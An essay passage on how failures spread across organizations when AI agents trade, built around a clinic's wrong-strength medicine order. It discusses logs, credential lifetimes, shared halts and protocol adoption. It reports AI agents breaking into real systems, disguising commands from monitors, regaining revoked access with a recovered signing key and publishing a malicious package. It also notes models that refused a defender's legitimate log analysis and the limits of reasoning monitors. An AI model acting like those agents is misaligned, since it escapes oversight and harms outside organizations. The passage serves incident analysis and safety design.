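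Opposed interests seem to make matters worse. Paliskara and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war. In the simulation by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, group leaders kept nearly all the gains from cooperation. In the Werewolf games that Reid and colleagues cite, the agents playing the deceiver usually won. This is a problem for a standard of conduct that starts with courtesy and becomes suspicious only once bad intent is clear, because a skilled deceiver will try to hide it. Even if Claude refuses to take orders from other agents, it can still believe a false statement from one of them about which tablets are in stock.

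*Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025), which Srinivasan and colleagues cite, showed that an attacker can combine two individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably complete alone. For example, one model might solve a difficult step that looks harmless while the other does the rest. Each developer could test its own model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

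### What conduct could do for the clinic

Training agents to behave well would help more with some of the four constraints that the clinic's analyst could not assign than with others. It would help most when the conversation contains evidence of the problem. A careful sales agent would question an order whose code and strength disagree. It could also tell customers that the catalogue had changed, if the supplier had told it, though the warning might not reach the tool company. But the agent can't see what the warehouse worker puts in the box.

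Good conduct helps less when a company replaces its agent. However conscientious the new sales agent is, it can't act on a correction it never received. It could ask the clinic to confirm every open order before dispatch. That is a reasonable habit to train, but it would slow down orders that nobody had corrected.

The antidote reserve is the hardest case, even if all three sales agents care about emergency patients and somehow learn that the region has 610 packs left. If each fills a routine order for ten, 580 remain. If all three hold back out of caution, a clinic goes without ten packs that the region could spare. Good training makes each agent more likely to respect a share that somebody set in advance, but it doesn't determine the shares.

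## Who can see a failure that crosses organizations, and who can stop it

Some orders will go wrong even if every agent behaves well. Someone then needs feedback to notice the failure and a means of acting on the process to correct it, but both are usually limited to that person's own organization. If the clinic's pharmacist opens a parcel and finds 10-milligram tablets, she can read her own agent's messages and stop that agent. But she can't see that the supplier renumbered its catalogue or stop the supplier from sending the wrong strength to every other clinic that uses the same tool.

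### Three correct logs

Suppose all three companies keep good logs. The clinic's log shows that its agent asked the tool for a code, received "A17" and ordered A17. The tool company's log shows a query that it answered from last month's copy of the catalogue. The supplier's log shows a valid order for A17, which now stands for 10-milligram tablets. All three logs are accurate, and the cause appears only when somebody compares them. Each company keeps its log on its own systems, under its own reference numbers, and has no duty to share it. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain.

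A shared trace would need a common reference number. The clinic's agent would attach it to the pharmacist's request, and every query, order and dispatch that followed would carry it. Each entry would also have to name the company behind it, which depends on the identity schemes described earlier.

Reid and colleagues would then have each company sign the record of its own agents' actions, and would combine the signed segments in a log that reveals tampering. Such logs commonly add to each entry a short code computed from the entry before it, so that if someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. A dishonest supplier could still change an entry and recompute the later codes without being caught, unless it had already given someone else one of those codes, for instance by including one in each order confirmation. A signed entry such as "5-milligram tablets packed" could also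 have been wrong when the supplier signed it.

A trace of this kind covers one order at a time, so it would explain the wrong tablets but not a shortage of the antidote, because every sale leading to the shortage looks correct. To see a shortage coming, someone would still need the regional total, which nobody collects.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, the two companies had to combine their records under pressure. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. The incident involved one developer's agents acting on an outsider rather than cooperating agents from several vendors, so it is good evidence about how organizations notice and stop failures, but weak evidence about how trade between agents fails.

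The evaluation group METR sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had the first chance to stop the agents. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about earlier activity inside the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and said there was no need to stop it. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

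The break-in at Hugging Face's production systems ran from July 11 to July 13, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed it without help. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security warnings, and the pattern among them exposed the intrusion. On July 13 the company locked out the agents that were still active. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working from a Modal customer's account.

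By then most of the agents had already stopped, at about the same moment early on July 12. METR thinks some external process probably killed them, but does not know why. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this halt, the largest in the incident, was probably not a response to it.

Hugging Face had shut the agents out without learning whose they were. It disclosed the attack on July 16, said it did not know which model was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

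OpenAI's next alert, on July 19, was about agents attacking its internal systems. While investigating it on July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI host name and the same storage account. These matches linked the two companies' records nine days after the break-in began and seven days after Hugging Face had ended it.

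A common reference number would probably not have saved those days, because agents that are breaking in have no reason to label their traffic. Shared traces should help more with honest mistakes, such as the outdated product code.

Even OpenAI, which owned the agents, had no single control that could stop them all. It stopped the active tests on July 20, reported the whole model family shut down by July 23, and then found and shut down one more version on July 29.

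The records also had gaps. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. METR had more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's side, but relied on the two companies for technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their own commands, though only on a small scale. A company should therefore store its part of any shared trace where its agents cannot write to it.

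Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the attack logs. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases it found, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, a Claude model working on a hacking exercise had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access and broke into real systems. As with OpenAI, these were one developer's agents acting on outsiders. Each run involved a single agent.

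| Model | What stopped or limited it at the time | Who traced it to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No reported intervention | Anthropic, on July 24 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public registry for Python software, removed its malicious package after about an hour | Anthropic, on July 24 |
| An internal research model | The model stopped once it concluded that its target was real | Anthropic, on July 24 |
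| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No reported intervention | Anthropic, in August |

Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on July 23. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and tried to contact the three affected organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. But the earliest of these cases dated from April, so an affected organization may have waited more than three months to hear about it. The fourth case happened in January and Anthropic's first search missed it, so at least six months passed before anyone connected it to Claude. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected.

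Anthropic could have halted any of these runs, and the organizations under attack could have blocked the agent, but no one at Anthropic or those organizations knew that anything was wrong. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. By comparison, Hugging Face's detection within days looks unusually good.

All four cases happened because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, left the internet connection open. Neither company noticed, just as no testing group caught the error in the Milstar data file.

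Anthropic has since tested its monitors on the same behavior, and its new live monitors catch it reliably. A monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the exercise as a simulation. This is a reason to give some of the monitoring to someone who sees the effects of the agent's actions rather than the agent's explanation of them.

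PyPI did that in a small way when its automatic checks removed the package without any information about who had published it or why. But 15 real systems had installed it during that hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further in. Removing the package stopped new installations but could not reverse the earlier ones.

### What one side cannot undo

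A company can restore only its own database from a backup. Hugging Face could make the stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but it had no comparable remedy for the four private code repositories that the agents had downloaded.

Ordinary purchases have the same feature. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realizes that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. By the time the company notices, the seller may have shipped goods or committed its own subcontractors. The company can complain through the marketplace, but it can't cancel the deal on its own.

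To undo the wrong order, the clinic has to make a second transaction, in which the supplier agrees to take the tablets back. No transaction can help a patient who has already swallowed some.

Mistakes are easier to fix before the deal is final. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state the terms they are about to accept. The clinic's agent would write "A17, 5 milligrams" and the supplier's agent "A17, 10 milligrams," and the mismatch would stop the order. They also suggest a clearance period before an agreed transaction takes effect. If the supplier held each routine order for 30 minutes, the pharmacist could correct a strength without anyone having to return a parcel. An emergency order for the antidote would need an exemption, but agents might learn to label routine orders as emergencies to avoid the wait.

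### How long a withdrawn credential keeps working

An outsider who wants to stop an agent usually has to get someone to revoke its credential. There is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check the credential that it has been revoked, so the agent may keep working until the credential expires.

Suppose that a fault doubles every *d* minutes and that a credential lasts *L* minutes. If the issuer revokes the credential just after renewing it, and nobody else hears, the fault can grow by a factor of

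2^(L/d)

before the credential runs out. For a fault that doubles every 5 minutes and a credential that lasts 60, this is 2¹², or 4,096. One wrong order has become about four thousand. With a 15-minute credential the factor is 8, and with a 5-minute credential it is 2.

The fault also keeps growing during the time people take to notice it. If they need 30 minutes before they revoke anything, the fault that doubles every 5 minutes will double six more times. It can then grow 262,144-fold with the 60-minute credential and 128-fold with the 5-minute one. Short lifetimes help much less if an organization takes days to notice the fault.

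The five-minute doubling time is an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one for agents that have to discover things for themselves. In METR's data, the number of agents posting on the main message board grew from 1 to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. Growth then slowed, and the number reached 76 after six hours. At the earlier rate, a fault would grow almost fourfold before a 60-minute credential expired. An outdated code that programs copy automatically could spread faster, but any fault slows down as it runs out of new agents to reach.

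Short lifetimes also make agents vulnerable to outages. If credentials last 5 minutes and the issuer's service fails for 6, every honest agent that depends on it stops. Expiry also doesn't help when an agent can make its own credentials. On July 19, agents in a separate OpenAI test recovered a key for signing credentials and used it to regain administrator access.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets have the longest experience with fast failures that cross organizations. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion.

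One trading halt worked well that afternoon. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. The exchange could stop all trading in that contract because it ran the only market for it.

Trading in shares was harder to stop because each share traded in many places at once. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other venues did not, so orders moved to venues with few buyers. The index did not fall far enough to trigger the market-wide halt introduced after the 1987 crash.

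The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body also canceled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from the level just before the crash. Both sides of each trade had to accept the cancellation because they had joined markets whose rules allowed it.

In June 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a common rule for pausing trading. If a large company's share price moved by 10% within five minutes, the exchange that listed the share would pause trading in it for five minutes, and every other venue had to do the same. Price bands later replaced these pauses, and the SEC approved a lower threshold for halting the whole market, which was reached four times in March 2020. The exchanges operate the halts, but the halts bind everyone because US stock exchanges must register with the SEC, which approves their rules.

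The SEC also had trouble with logs. It and the futures regulator took almost five months to publish their full account of a crash that lasted minutes, partly because they had to assemble trading records from many places. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build one audit trail covering all of them, but brokers only began reporting to it in 2020, so a shared audit trail can take most of a decade even when a regulator has the power to order it.

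Unlike agents, shares also have a price that every venue can watch, so a halt rule such as "10% in five minutes" means the same thing to all of them. The antidote reserve has a similar number, the 600 packs, if somebody collects that figure. The renumbered catalogue has no such number. A marketplace might watch for a sudden rise in returned parcels, but that rise would come only after the tablets had arrived.

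### Whether anyone has arranged halts for agents

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues wrote that the components for stopping a cascade among agents were well understood, but that no standards body had brought the operators together to assemble them. A halt would have to work across marketplaces, registries and identity providers, and a rollback would have to coordinate records that no single operator controls.

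For halts and rollback, this still seems to be true in December. There has been more progress on telling people about incidents. On August 4 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the alliance would notify the affected parties and point out recurring failures. Hugging Face helped lead the drafting. If such a channel had been working in July, it might have connected the two companies sooner, but only after OpenAI had noticed something to report.

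The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists threats and worrying model capabilities among the subjects the agreement covers. A forum brief treats incident response separately, defining it as containing an incident and recovering from it, and assigns it to internal teams and affected parties. This matches what happened in July, when each company contained what it could reach.

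The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehavior systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. On September 29, the White House published an accord on AI safety practices. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary, and most of the marketplaces, registries and identity providers that would be needed for a shared halt did not sign.

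### Arguments against a shared stop

Frequent false alarms could make a shared stop useless. Suppose a real cascade happens once a year, and a monitor checks for one every five minutes and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. A year has 105,120 checks, so the monitor would wrongly halt trade about 105 times for each real cascade, and people would soon switch it off. If a halt required two monitors whose errors were independent, false halts would fall to about one in ten years. This requirement would also miss more cascades, because two monitors that each catch 90% would both catch only 81%.

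The threat of a halt can also cause trouble. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide halt that closed trading early on two of its first four days. Traders seemed to have rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended the mechanism that week. Reid and colleagues would keep the triggers for halting agents secret so that nobody can game them. US stock markets publish theirs, which lets members check that an operator followed its own rules. Publishing the triggers seems safer when the body that sets them can stop competitors from trading.

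A halt is also a command, so STPA's check for unsafe control actions applies to it. Stopping every order for the antidote would protect the 600 packs but could kill the patient who needs one of them. Reid and colleagues' tiered responses suit this case better because they slow activity before pausing it. The marketplace could slow routine orders, then stop them, while a person takes emergency orders by telephone.

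The comparison should also include the consequences of not halting. OpenAI's responders let the test continue on June 27. If they had halted it by mistake, they would have lost some research time. They had an alert and worked for the company that owned the agents, and a shared body would usually not have both advantages.

Somebody could abuse a stop mechanism, for example by reporting a fault at a rival in its busiest week, and an attacker could forge a stop command. OpenAI's agents ran into a version of the forgery problem. They had developed their own HOLD, VETO and STOP commands on the message board, where anyone could post under any name, and one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another and triggering an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents, but it also found one agent that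 appeared to act on a signed message without checking the signature.

A stop shared between companies would need the same signatures, and software that refuses unsigned commands. The rules could also require two organizations to agree to a stop, end it automatically after an hour unless they renewed it, and make them publish their reasons afterwards. A rival could still cause an hour's loss, but it would need another organization's agreement and the stop would become public.

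Legal exposure is harder to remove by design. If a marketplace halts orders for A17 and the fault turns out to lie elsewhere, the supplier has lost a day's sales and may sue. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have. Members can agree when they join that nobody is liable for a halt made in good faith, but that agreement doesn't bind outsiders. Three suppliers that jointly stop selling an antidote may also look like a cartel. Both problems are smaller if a public body with the legal power to order a halt does so.

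Reporting also carries legal risk, because a company that says "those were our agents" gives evidence to anyone who might sue it. Hugging Face had already gone to the police when OpenAI came forward, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A confidential channel such as SAFE lowers that risk, but it would have to tell other companies enough for them to know what to search for. Anthropic found its own cases because OpenAI had gone public.

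## Whether enough parties will adopt shared rules

A confidential reporting channel works only if the company whose agents caused the problem takes part. Marketplace agreements, registries and protocol extensions also depend on participation. If the clinic's purchasing agent sends the prescribed strength with every order but no supplier's software reads it, the clinic has done extra work without making its patients safer.

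Reports of adoption often treat three separate steps as one. A company can adopt a protocol, which lets its agents exchange messages with other companies' agents. It can turn on optional safety features, such as a signature on its agent card. It can also enforce those features by refusing to deal with agents that lack them. A supplier that had only adopted the protocol would count as an A2A user, even though its warehouse could still ship the wrong tablets.

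### Who uses the protocols

The number of organizations backing A2A grew from more than 50 to more than 150 in its first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Rijo's November 2026 article lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the companies whose agent platforms support A2A natively. But according to a picture caption in that article, only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. The caption doesn't name the firms or define "use," so the figure is weak evidence for or against wide adoption.

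An August 2026 audit on veda.ng separates four stages of adoption: a specification exists, developers install the software, somebody runs agents or servers that use it, and strangers can find them. MCP is far ahead of A2A on installation, with 328 million downloads of its Python kit in 30 days compared with 14 million for A2A's. The audit's figure of 803 downloads for A2A in JavaScript doesn't cover the official kit, because the audit looked up a package called "a2a" and the project publishes its kit under another name. Download counts also overstate deliberate adoption of MCP, because other AI software installs its kit automatically.

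The audit then checked 28 large consumer and business websites and found no agent card on any of them. Between 12 and 14 of the sites published llms.txt, a text file that helps language models read a site. That file is easy to publish and can't act, whereas an agent card lets strangers' programs send work to a live agent. Companies that have spent years keeping bots out have reason to hesitate. The sample is small and doesn't capture private deployments, but the much larger probe described earlier also found very few cards.

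Companies have a commercial reason to share a protocol. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, estimates that custom connections for deals with the platforms that sell publishers' ad space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). Even so, the industry has two rival agent protocols. Branscombe suggests one motive for such rivalry is that whoever controls how services can be found also influences which ones get found.

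A company that adopts a shared standard saves all of those days even if it leaves every optional safety feature off.

### How many use the safety features

Measurements of authentication on MCP servers vary with where the researchers looked. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers on the open internet and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools to a caller with no credentials. Later that year another security company, Astrix, examined the code of about 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88% needed credentials. But often these credentials only give the server access to the service behind it and don't verify who is calling the server. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the web's standard method for granting limited access.

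Both figures are more than a year old, and neither describes all MCP servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) warns that samples from code repositories give a biased picture of the servers that are running. Its search of eleven kinds of sources confirmed 640 live servers in July 2026. A missing login is not always a fault, since a server that only publishes public documents may not need one. The clinic's catalogue tool might not need one either, and a login would not have corrected its outdated code.

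Identity markers seem even rarer. The advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab runs an agent registry that approves an entry only if the company's domain name, legal entity and privacy-compliance number all match, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's agent registry hits 10 with Amazon*. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab summit confronts an agentic web that already arrived* reports that the registry had 10 entries in mid-March 2026. The public ERC-8004 registries are far larger, but most of their registrations were placeholders.

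Publishers no longer want to rely on bots identifying themselves voluntarily, and 300 publishing executives took a bill to Washington that would require AI scraping bots to do so (Rijo, 2026, *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are*). Voluntary rules are harder to establish for scrapers than for purchasing agents because scrapers generally gain more from anonymity.

### Personal Agent Protocol

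The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy," is a 2026 attempt to give both companies and users a reason to adopt shared rules for how a person's own agent deals with a company. Its designers argue that companies must now either shut agents out or let them log in to the customer's account with all of the customer's powers. Companies then put effort into detecting agents, which try to avoid detection.

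A company that joins publishes a file on its website telling agents how to sign in and which interfaces they may use. The user signs in on the company's page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking. In conversations, each side states whether it is a person or an AI.

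The user gets more done without giving the agent a password. The agent's maker gets one method that works at every participating company and is faster than clicking through web pages. The company decides which agents to admit, and it can follow a customer's session across its website, its programming interfaces and its own agent. It can join with only a website and add the rest later.

The design is promising because limited permission is both a safety feature and what each side wants from the deal, so a company can't easily take the commercial benefit without the safety feature. But a company's file has no effect until personal agents read it, and agent makers have little reason to make their agents read such files until many companies publish them. The protocol is at version 0.1, and the companies in its published examples are fictional. It would also need an industry extension to help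 the clinic, because permission to "make changes" covers an order for 10-milligram tablets as well as one for 5-milligram tablets.

### Web encryption and secure routing

Earlier internet standards faced the same problem, and their adoption varied widely. Websites could encrypt their traffic from the mid-1990s, but only about 40% of page loads were encrypted at the end of 2015. The necessary certificates cost money, and someone had to install and renew them by hand. In December 2015, Let's Encrypt began offering the public free certificates, with software that renewed them automatically. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began labeling unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Let's Encrypt, using data from the Firefox browser, put the encrypted share of page loads at 58% in June 2017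 and 81% in February 2020.

Routing security has taken much longer. Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach, and for a long time they accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008, Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country. It accidentally announced to other networks that YouTube's addresses were in its own network, which made YouTube unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

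The remedy requires the holder of a block of addresses to sign a record stating which network may announce them, and other networks to reject announcements that contradict it. The registries that allocate addresses began to offer signing in 2011. According to the monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency, signed records did not cover half of the routes in the older and larger address system until May 2024. The figures for encryption and routing use different measures, and weighting by traffic would make adoption in routing look higher, because large networks signed early. Still, encryption doubled its share in about four years, while signed records took thirteen years to cover half of those routes.

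The difference is who else has to act. A website's first certificate immediately better protected the site and its visitors, because nearly every visitor's browser could already use it. But hardly anybody checked signed routing records in 2011, so when a network signed its first one that year, a false announcement would have spread just as far as before.

This can be put as a rough condition. Let *B* be what a feature saves an adopter if everyone it deals with can use the feature, *c* the cost, and *p* the share of its dealings that are with parties who already can. Adoption pays when

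*pB* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*B*

*p* started close to 1 for encryption but near zero for routing. For encryption, free certificates then lowered *c*, and browser warnings raised *B* by making it embarrassing for sites not to encrypt.

Suppose the medicine supplier would spend $3,000 a year to number its catalogue editions and refuse orders based on old ones, and would save $12,000 a year in returned parcels if every order named its edition. The supplier would break even if a quarter of orders did so. At 10%, it would save only $1,200, for a net loss of $1,800, so it waits, and its customers wait too.

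Features that need a whole chain of participants do worse. The edition number reaches the supplier only if both the tool company and the clinic pass it on. If half of tool companies and half of clinics do so, independently of each other, a quarter of orders carry it. Internet engineers published a stronger routing standard, BGPsec, in 2017, but almost nobody has deployed it. Under BGPsec, every network along a route adds a signature. If half of all networks took part at random, only one in 16 four-network routes would have complete signatures.

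### What the first adopter of each feature would gain

The safety features proposed for agents fall at very different points on this scale:

| Feature | Who else must take part before it helps | Likely spread without compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication on a company's own server | Callers whose software can log in | Fast, if setup is cheap |
| Signed tool description | Nobody, to detect a change, since a client can store a copy; the publisher, to prove who made it | Fast for stored copies, slower for signatures |
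| Strength in every order, or a token that carries it | One supplier and one customer | Pair by pair |
| Signed agent card or verified identity | Counterparties that check it | Slow at first |
| Signed payment permission | The buyer, the merchant and the payment company | Depends on the card networks |
| Provenance label | The tool company, the clinic and the supplier | Slow |
| Shared trace or incident log | Every company that handled the order | Slow |
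| Shared halt | Most of the competing marketplaces | Very slow, because whoever halts alone loses trade |
| A fixed share of the antidote reserve | All three suppliers | Unlikely, because whoever holds back alone loses sales |

Of the two additions that would have caught the clinic's mistaken order, the stated strength is therefore easier to adopt. It needs only two companies, rather than the three needed for a provenance label, and both benefit from it whatever the rest of the industry does. A clinic that buys most of its medicines from one supplier could protect most of its orders with a single agreement. Web encryption could not start on such a small scale, though it hardly needed to.

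The reserve fails the condition for a different reason. *B* is negative for the supplier that moves first, and cheaper software can't fix that. The lasting institutions Ostrom studied used monitoring and penalties to deal with this problem, and the suppliers would need either the same measures or a law.

### Whether a few large platforms are enough

An optimist would reply that a few influential companies can bring about adoption without most parties having to choose it. Website owners adopted encryption after a handful of browser makers made its absence visible, though not all of the owners were interested in it. Similarly, in February 2024 Google began to require anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to authenticate those messages. Google later reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users.

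Even routing gives this view some support. AT&T began to reject invalid announcements from other networks in 2019, and several large carriers followed. By 2022 the network-monitoring company Kentik estimated that an invalid announcement spread only a third to a half as far as it otherwise would. This didn't require most of the world's networks to check anything. If a marketplace that carried 40% of the supplier's orders required edition numbers, the $1,800 loss would become an $1,800 gain.

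Similar choke points may exist for agents. Huawei already decides which protocol other companies' apps must use to reach its phone assistant. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, changed its crawler controls around the time the publishers went to Congress.

The makers of coding tools may also be able to spread shared rules. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of who writes MCP tools, checked the first month of each server's code for signs of AI help. The rise from 6% to 62% cited by Reid and colleagues is the change in the share of newly created servers with such signs between January 2025 and February 2026. Across all 177,436 tools in the study, the share was 36%. Claude accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers. If that proportion held in February 2026, one company's coding agent helped write roughly four in ten new servers. If that agent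 added a login and accurate tool labels by default, those features could spread without a campaign. However, a default can't guarantee that labels stay accurate, and a mistake in the default could be copied into thousands of servers.

Enforcement by platforms has limits that the encryption example doesn't show. A marketplace can't verify what a warehouse worker put in a box, whereas a browser can verify a certificate in a fraction of a second. A marketplace also gives up commissions when it turns sellers away, while browser makers lost little by warning people about unencrypted pages. Platforms may not agree on what to require, as the two advertising protocols suggest, and an agent that one platform refuses can trade directly or pay in stablecoins. Reid and colleagues set out to identify the coordination gaps that markets and voluntary standards fail to close, and the reserve looks like one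 of them unless the platform handles nearly all of the region's trade.

On current evidence, pressure from platforms seems likely to spread features that a program can check in the message itself, such as a signature or a required strength field. Such pressure seems much less likely to make three competitors hold back stock.

Researchers could get better evidence by listing every agent on a large marketplace before it makes a feature compulsory, then following the same agents for a year, including those that leave. If most of them comply and keep the feature on when they trade elsewhere, the optimists are right about that feature. If a marketplace with 60% of all trade loses a third of its trade to venues without the rule, the rule's coverage falls to 40%, and the sellers who left are probably the ones it was meant to restrain. *Exposed by Design* ran its MCP tests in the month the new version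 of the specification came out, so repeating them would show whether running servers have changed along with the specification.

Such a study should also count wrong deliveries per 10,000 orders, both on and off the marketplace, because that rate might not change even if every agent card had a valid signature.
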